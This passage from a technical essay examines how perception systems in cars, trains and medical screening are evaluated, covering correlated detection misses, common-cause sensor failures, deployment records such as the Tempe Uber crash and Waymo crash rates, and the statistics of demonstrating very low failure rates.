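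The method also assumes that the pedestrian doesn't move and that the car knows the position of every detected object, and it doesn't include a tracker. Leaving out the tracker probably makes the results too pessimistic, but assuming that each detection is independent of the last can make them far too optimistic.

### Misses that last

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, so its recall is 90% whether or not the misses are independent. If they are independent, the probability that it misses her in every frame of a given five-frame sequence is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%. If each miss is followed by another with a probability of 0.9, the probability of missing her in all five frames is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066, or 6.6%.

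Misses often have causes that last longer than one frame. A van may hide most of the pedestrian's body, low sun may shine into the camera, or she may be pushing an object that rarely appears in the training data. In the persistent case above, a miss lasts ten frames on average, compared with 1.1 frames in the independent case. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 15 metres during an average persistent miss.

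Persistent misses also make the car at the crossing fail more often. With a detection rate of 99% and independent misses, the car fails to stop in 0.03% of encounters. If each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the car fails in about 1%, or 33 times as often. Raising the detection rate then helps much less, because a single cause can produce all the misses needed for a failure.

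Differences between pedestrians have a similar effect. A detector that always finds 90% of pedestrians and never finds the other 10% also has a recall of 90%. A longer approach gives the car no extra chance of detecting someone in the second group. A tracker can't help either, because it can only bridge gaps for an object that the detector has already found. An engineer who multiplies per-frame probabilities would calculate a negligible risk for a person the detector will never find.

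### Sensors that fail together

Multiplying probabilities can be just as misleading for backup sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system needs them to detect something. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause that disables both. If p is the failure probability of each sensor and β is the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

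βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00001 + 0.00000098

This is about 11 in a million, and the shared failures account for almost all of it. If 10% of failures are shared, the result is about 101 in a million.

Detecting a shared fraction of 1% takes a lot of data. In a million demands, the camera would fail about 1,000 times. The radar would also fail on about one of those occasions if the failures were independent, and on about 11 if 1% were shared. Testers must record both sensors during the same events, because separate tests couldn't reveal the difference, however long they lasted.

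Whether a design appears acceptable can depend on the assumption that failures are independent. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) analyses obstacle detection for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The design has three modules with two channels each, and the train reverts to a safe state unless all three modules agree. The paper calculates that, if the channels fail independently, dangerous failures would occur less than once in 10 million hours, even if all the sensors are cameras.

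That is a strong assumption for cameras filming the same track through the same fog. Neural networks with similar training data may also make the same mistakes, as Guo's 66 image classifiers did on some correctly labelled pictures.

Suppose each of three modules misses an obstacle once in 100 encounters. All three miss it once in a million encounters if their failures are independent, but about 100 times in a million if 1% of the failures are common to all three. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other sensor types, such as radar or infrared, to reduce the risk further. This is likely to help more than adding cameras, because fog and darkness affect these sensors differently from cameras.

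Requiring agreement also makes false alarms stop the train more often. If each of the three modules raises one false alarm per 100 hours, at different times, the train stops unnecessarily three times in that period.

### Metrics for a system in use

For a car, the path from perception errors to harm can be written as a product:

serious injuries per hour = encounters per hour × missed hazards per encounter × collisions per missed hazard × serious injuries per collision

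An encounter here is any occasion when the car must react to someone to avoid a collision. A missed hazard is an encounter in which perception fails to report the person in time. Suppose the tolerable rate is one serious injury per 10 million hours of driving, and the car has two encounters per hour. Suppose also that half of missed hazards lead to a collision, and a fifth of those collisions cause a serious injury. Perception can then miss at most one hazard per 2 million encounters. On a route with a tenth as many encounters per hour, the limit would be one per 200,000.

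The other metrics help engineers estimate the terms in this product, find out why the system misses hazards, or measure adverse effects that the product leaves out.

| Metric | Unit | Data needed | What benchmarks usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Probability per encounter | Whole encounters, with a record of who required a reaction | Enough dangerous encounters |
| Length of misses | Seconds, as a distribution | The identity of each object across closely spaced frames | Scores that depend on the order of frames |
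| Detection distance minus stopping distance | Metres per encounter | Distance at first reliable detection, speed, delay and road grip | Distant objects and braking data |
| False interventions | Number per hour of operation | Long recordings of ordinary use, and the planner's response | Uneventful driving and a planner |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Timestamps from the vehicle's own hardware | Real-time operation |
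| Unusable inputs | Share of operating time or of patients | Every input, including those the system rejected | Failed or discarded recordings |
| Performance in the worst condition | Same unit as the metric in question | Enough encounters in every condition within the operational design domain | Rare conditions |
| Harm | Injuries per million miles or per 1,000 patients | Outcomes, amount of use and a comparison group | Any outcomes |

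The number of missed hazards is hard to calculate from benchmark labels because the same person is labelled in many frames. The PointPillars matrices contain 23,500 pedestrian labels, but up to 40 of them can come from one person in a 20-second scene. Most of the labelled pedestrians also required no reaction from the car. The braking-demand metrics of Kaul and colleagues can help to select the encounters in which the car had to react.

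The duration of misses should be reported as a distribution because an average can hide the dangerous ones. If 99 misses last a tenth of a second and one lasts five seconds, the average is only 0.15 seconds. The nuScenes labels identify the same object across frames, but they are half a second apart, so they can't be used to measure the duration of shorter misses.

Detection distance matters only in relation to stopping distance, which is v·t + v²/(2a) for speed v, delay t and braking rate a. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 26 metres to stop from 15 m/s and 90 metres from 30 m/s. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres from 15 m/s. The matrices in Badithela's thesis chapter contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres, so they can't show whether a car would detect one early enough to stop from 30 m/s, or from 15 m/s on the wet road.

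Each tenth of a second of delay adds 3 metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 30 m/s. Engineers should measure delay from the moment an object becomes visible until the planner receives a usable report. The detector's processing time is only part of this. YOLOv3 can process up to 100 images per second, but a tracker that waits for three consecutive detections before reporting an object adds further delay. The slowest cases matter most, so the 99th percentile of delay is more informative than the average.

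A small error rate per frame can produce many false interventions per hour. At ten frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames in an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a phantom object and the car brakes for each one, it brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times per hour. If it ignores phantoms that last only one frame, it may not brake at all. The number of false interventions therefore depends on the planner, which most detection benchmarks don't include.

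Any accuracy figure must come with the share of inputs the system could not use. Suppose a medical system gives no result for 200 of 1,000 patients because their images are blurred, and makes eight errors among the other 800. Its error rate is 1% for the images it accepts, but a fifth of the patients still need another examination. If the developer removed blurred images from the test set, the test would not reveal this problem.

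Averages can also hide a dangerous condition. If a detector misses 0.1% of hazards in most conditions and 5% in heavy spray, and spray accounts for 1% of encounters, the average is only 0.15%. But the highest measured rate may reflect chance. With 20 conditions, 50 encounters in each and a true miss rate of 2% in all of them, the probability that at least one condition will have a measured miss rate of 6% or more is about 80%. Testers should therefore report a confidence interval for each condition and collect more data where the rate looks high.

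People ultimately care about harm per mile or per patient, which includes the effects of everything else in the system. It is also the slowest metric to measure, and it requires records from actual use. The other metrics can give earlier warnings. For example, if misses last longer after a software update, the increase could show up long before anyone is hurt.

### Requirements that depend on the planner and on people

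Most of these metrics have no fixed pass mark for perception alone. Under the same assumptions about delay and braking, a car needs 26 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but only about 9 metres if it slows to 8 m/s near crossings. A detector that finds pedestrians reliably only within 20 metres could therefore be adequate at the lower speed but dangerous at the higher one.

The thesis chapter derives such a requirement using assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Let TP be the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises and d the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10 units. The system must satisfy its requirement with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d). The controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, provided that TP is at least 0.6. Combining these conditions gives

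TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and TP ≥ 0.6

The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit, about 70% at 5 units, and 60% from 7 units onwards. These requirements may seem lenient because the system target is lenient, at 89% for 1 unit and zero for 10 units. The method as used here could not support a target of 99%, because the required TP would be 102%. Even with a perfect detector, the controller's formula guarantees only 95.8%. The formula is a straight-line lower bound and may understate what the car can do, so a stricter target would need a more precise bound.

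The same controller is much less sensitive to errors on other obstacles. Raising the recognition rate by 10 percentage points adds almost 16 points to the guaranteed probability for pedestrians but only 0.7 points for other obstacles. These values apply to one controller, and engineers would have to recalculate them if the planner changed, even if the detector stayed the same.

Recognising more pedestrians is not always safer. In one of the chapter's models, a detector with 99% recall and 60% precision reports a pedestrian at 33% of the steps when none is there. A car that reacts to every report may then stop at crossings where nobody is waiting. Such stops violate the requirement in the example, although the danger depends on the traffic behind the car.

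People make the requirements harder to define, because their behaviour can change with the system's performance. Suppose detector A misses 10% of tumours, and a radiologist who checks every scan carefully finds 80% of the tumours it misses. Together they miss 2%. Detector B misses only 5%, but the radiologist comes to trust it and finds only half of the tumours it misses. Together they miss 2.5%, so more tumours are missed with the better detector.

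The numbers are hypothetical, but the same problem can arise with a driver who supervises an automated car. If false alarms are frequent, the driver may start to ignore warnings, and if the system rarely needs help, the driver may stop paying attention. A fault tree that assigns a fixed probability to "the driver intervenes" would leave out both effects. Engineers need to measure that probability with the actual system, after drivers have become used to it.

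## What records from deployed systems show

Hospitals, accident investigators and vehicle makers keep records of what happens when perception systems are in use. These records cover inputs that test sets leave out, as well as how people act on the system's output. They can therefore show effects that benchmarks do not measure, but it is often hard to tell which part of the system caused them.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

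Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places that might be cancer on a mammogram, or breast X-ray. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*. Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret the same stored cases with and without the software.

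The reader study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal. Thirty-one were from women with an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Nineteen radiologists reread the mammograms. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without it, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women, compared with 17%.

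CAD added 58 correct detections and 118 false recalls, about two false recalls per additional cancer detected. But a quarter of the women in the study had cancer. In a screening population where 5 women in 1,000 have it, the same changes in the two rates would add about one detected cancer and 140 false recalls per 2,000 women. The software also marked something on 82% of the healthy cases. Radiologists who see that many false marks every day may learn to ignore them, and a short reader study would not show this effect.

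In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) described a debate over whether computer-aided detection (CAD) worked in practice, although they expected CAD to become more important. Lehman and colleagues (2015) then compared hundreds of thousands of routine US mammograms read with or without CAD and found no gain in accuracy. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the clinics or patients may have hidden a small benefit. The study is still much better evidence about routine screening than a reader study, because the radiologists were making decisions about real patients.

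### The MASAI trial

A more recent system did better in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

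The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which took two more years to measure. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results for almost 106,000 women:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
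| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the interval includes both a 35% decrease and an 18% increase. ICT&health's headline therefore overstates the result. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

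Sensitivity, which was higher with AI, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, those that appear before the next round. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the sensitivities then imply about 340 and 260 cancers found at screening. AI-supported screening thus found nearly 80 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11. Chance may explain part of this difference, but many of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Longer follow-up is needed to establish whether finding them early saves lives or leads to women being treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

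A benchmark of stored mammograms could have measured how well the AI ranks images by risk, but not how many women develop cancer after a radiologist using the AI has told them they are healthy, or how much work the AI saves radiologists. Saving them work is valuable even if interval cancers do not fall, because breast radiologists are scarce.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, so the test could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were too poor to grade.

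*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system to grade eye photographs. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as ungradable, and nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist even if their eyes were healthy. A strict quality check reduces the number of wrong grades, but it can also lead to unnecessary travel for patients and unnecessary appointments for specialists.

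The system also did well in practice. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's accuracy for vision-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. Referrals went to 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included eye disease, poor vision and ungradable images.

Retina specialists also checked every image to protect patients, so the study could not show how much specialist time the system would save if it worked alone. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes the data as good evidence of robustness but lists the system's effect on human graders' workload among the open questions.

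### The Tempe crash, second by second

Investigators can reconstruct a single crash in far more detail than any fleet statistic provides. A report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what Uber's software recorded as the car approached Elaine Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
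|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

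The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

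Keeping the history might not have been enough to predict the pedestrian's path. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to have some history, and it still predicted that she would follow the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

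If the detector had called Herzberg a vehicle in every frame, it would have been wrong about her class just as often, but the software would have kept a record of her sideways movement. A score that counts classification errors frame by frame would be the same in both cases.

The planning software also suppressed hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but not brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

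The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how these failures affected the outcome. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. A correct prediction at that point would probably have saved her. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop in time within those limits. Uber later removed the delay and allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast. With these changes and the same maximum braking, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39.

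Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the factory-fitted system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

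Supervision also failed. The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

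The record in this case is good enough to separate failures of perception, prediction, planning, procedure and supervision. It can't be used to divide the blame among them, because correcting any one of several failures would probably have prevented the death.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Much less public information is available on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect: FSD fails to detect when conditions such as glare or dust have degraded the cameras' view, and fails to warn the driver appropriately.

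On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents. Tesla had started work on an update to its degradation detection in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

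NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asked Tesla for much of the information needed to separate the possible causes, including crash videos, the time between the last visibility warning and each crash, and the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked why Tesla changed a warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the investigation was continuing, with an estimated 3.2 million vehicles affected.

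Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the nine drivers received a warning in time to act on it. Supervision failed as well as perception if a driver had five seconds' warning and did nothing, but it could hardly have helped if the warning came half a second before impact.

Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility from these nine crashes would also require an estimate of how far people drive with FSD in those conditions. In its letter, NHTSA asks for mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare.

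In some crashes, it isn't clear whether the system was driving. Digital Trends reports that in October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence of a perception failure.

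### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo operates robotaxis without a human driver, and its published record is the best evidence so far that automated driving can be safe. Over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

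An earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 11 types of crash. Waymo says the paper found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 50 for human drivers and about 3 for its own cars. If such crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is also exact, the reduction is between 82% and 99%, which is still very large.

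But the human figure is itself an estimate, and there are several reasons to question it:

- Human drivers and robotaxis may use different streets. Quartz (2026) describes the human drivers as travelling identical routes, but Waymo claims only that they drove in the same areas. Within an area, a robotaxi company can avoid difficult junctions.
- An average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars. Someone who wants to know whether a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car needs a different baseline.
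- Robotaxis drive empty between rides. An empty car has no occupants who could be injured, so the same collision may injure fewer people. Airbag deployments are less sensitive to this, which makes the 82% reduction in them useful as a check.
- People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. This affects serious crashes much less.

The errors these objections point to would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If a fair baseline were 25 serious crashes instead of 50, the reduction would still be 88%, and the advantage would disappear only if the baseline were about 17 times too high. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, as the MASAI trial was, and it applies only to the kinds of streets where Waymo operates. Quartz reports that analysts object to generalising from pre-mapped urban roads.

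The crash rates are also weak evidence about perception on its own. Waymo's cars might crash less because they detect people better, because they keep more distance, or because they never get tired. The rates support a claim about the safety of the whole service, which is what a passenger needs to know, but an engineer could not use them to set the miss rate of a detector in another car.

### What field data lack

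Crash records omit most of the errors that could have warned of a crash. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. Across all its test locations, Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the test car. These records did not show that the software could not predict the path of someone crossing between junctions, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Counting how often the software predicted these pedestrians' paths wrongly, or how often operators had to brake for them, could have revealed the problem before the fatal crash.

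US reporting rules do not fill this gap. According to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*, manufacturers must report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. This requirement does not cover cases in which the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash.

Software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo's 220 million miles were driven over several years, and a new version may be better or worse than the ones that drove most of them. At the human rate implied by Waymo's figures, 20 million miles would include only four or five serious crashes, so a new version must drive for a long time before its record is informative. An update can change performance considerably. When Uber simulated its own crash with software from September 2018, the car identified the pedestrian at 88 metres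 and braked in time. The earlier 50,000 drives provided no evidence about how that version would perform.

Operators also choose where and when to drive. Uber did not test in Tempe in heavy rain or snow, or on highways. Phoenix accounts for 80.6 million of Waymo's miles and Atlanta for 5.4 million. At the human crash rate for Waymo's areas as a whole, human drivers would have had about one serious crash over Atlanta's 5.4 million miles. The 94% reduction therefore mainly reflects driving in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and a problem specific to Atlanta could easily go unnoticed.

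Most of the data also come from the companies whose products are being examined. Uber gave investigators comprehensive recordings, which is why the Tempe crash can be reconstructed to a tenth of a second. TechRadar describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas stopped on freeways and other vehicles hit them. Tesla redacted the software version, its account of what happened, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The cars may have braked for objects that didn't exist, or stopped because the drivers were asleep or ill.

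A company may also be unable to find all the relevant crashes in its own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes in poor visibility could be higher than nine.

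## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Even with complete and honest records, demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more testing. A car that averages one failure every 2,000 hours has a 61% chance of driving 1,000 hours without one. Driving 1,000 hours without a failure therefore rules out only rates so high that the car would almost certainly have failed in that time.

### The limit after a perfect test

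Suppose a tester runs n independent tests, each with the same unknown probability of failure p. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system's failure probability per test were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing n tests without a failure. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The number of tests rises to 4.7 million if the plan allows one failure, and to 6.3 million if it allows two.

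A detector that made no mistakes on the 6,019 labelled frames in the nuScenes validation set could still have an error rate as high as about one frame in 2,000. This limit assumes that the frames are independent, which they are not.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would provide the same information. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe dependence by the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. Call this probability c. If each result depends only on the previous one, as in the earlier example of persistent misses, a run of failures lasts 1/(1 − c) frames on average. Runs are rarer than single failures would be, so a test can more easily miss them all. The effective sample size is then about n(1 − c):

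| Assumption | Effective number of tests | Upper limit after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 6,019 | 1 in 2,000 frames |
| c = 0.9 | about 600 | 1 in 200 frames |
| Each scene is a single test | 150 | 1 in 50 scenes |

A perfect score provides no information about c, because there are no failures to examine. Testers have to estimate c from other detectors or choose a cautious value. Even 150 may be too high, since several scenes can come from the same drive.

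All three rows imply the same limit on separate failure episodes, about three per 50 minutes of driving, or 3.6 per hour. To claim fewer than one episode in 10,000 hours, a tester would need 30,000 hours without a failure, or 36,000 times the driving in the validation set.

### Miles needed to compare cars with human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their formula for a test without failures is

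n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R the probability of completing a mile without a failure. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, the result is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average three fatal failures in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of having none. A car ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time.

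Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes more driving, because the tester must distinguish two similar rates. If h is the human rate and a is the car's true rate, the required distance is

n = a × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly calling the car better to 5%, and the 0.842 provides an 80% chance of recognising a car that really is better. Kalra and Paddock give these results:

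| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

For a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. For a 50% reduction, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, so large improvements are much easier to demonstrate.

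Waymo has now driven 220 million miles, which is close to the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. But it drove those miles with a service already on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before release.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes during the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list message in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out this assumption. He still agrees that supporting an acceptable safety claim takes a long time if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

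### The 1993 arguments about ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers encountered this problem much earlier. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that this is a reasonable target. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

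Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will continue to work. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derive that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing has this probability of surviving a further time t:

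t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. A 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure likewise requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 while total testing time rose by a factor of 12. In another program, removing the first six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. Extrapolating from this, Butler and Finelli estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

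These arguments treat the software as a black box, so they also apply to neural networks. Cars have a less extreme target, though. At 25 mph, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliable" for rates below one per 10 million hours, so a car as safe as human drivers would fall just outside that range, and one ten times safer would fall within it.

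Some later papers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, which leaves room for methods that use evidence beyond failure-free operation.

### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. The assessor expresses this belief as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when testing produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

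*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to automated cars. The assessor only has to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Of all the prior distributions that fit this partial belief, CBI uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

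Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p. In the worst case, the safe possibilities all lie at ε and the unsafe ones lie just above p, where a test is least likely to expose them. After n miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is the human fatality rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the distance needed for 95% confidence is:

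| Prior confidence θ | Miles without a fatal failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is a hundred times lower than the one to be demonstrated needs only a quarter of the test distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Most of the case therefore depends on evidence from before the road test.

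Such evidence is hard to obtain. One source is the record of earlier products from the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if all n met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful products, and showing that each one met the target would take an enormous amount of driving.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a more practical source is a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a system may not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. This helps only with failures that the backup can detect and prevent. Strigini (2025) also gives reason to be cautious about analysis as evidence, observing in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents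 are often wrong.

A single death can also eliminate the reduction in required test miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use one fatal failure in 10¹⁵ miles as an example of the lowest rate any car could achieve. With that value and θ = 90%, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles if one fatal failure occurs, compared with 435 million in a conventional test that allows for one. Under the worst-case prior, the safe possibilities are so safe that the death almost certainly came from an unsafe car.

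### Counting more frequent events

Crashes are 174 times as frequent as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so testers can measure them with far less driving. Near misses and hard braking are even more frequent. Testers can use these surrogate events to draw conclusions about deaths only if the ratio between the two is known and stable. If an automated car has half as many crashes as human drivers but each crash is twice as likely to kill someone, its fatality rate is the same as theirs.

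Checking the ratio can take as much driving as the method saves. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one crash in 174 is fatal, a tester needs about 520 crashes without a death. At the human crash rate, that takes 275 million miles, the same distance needed to measure deaths directly.

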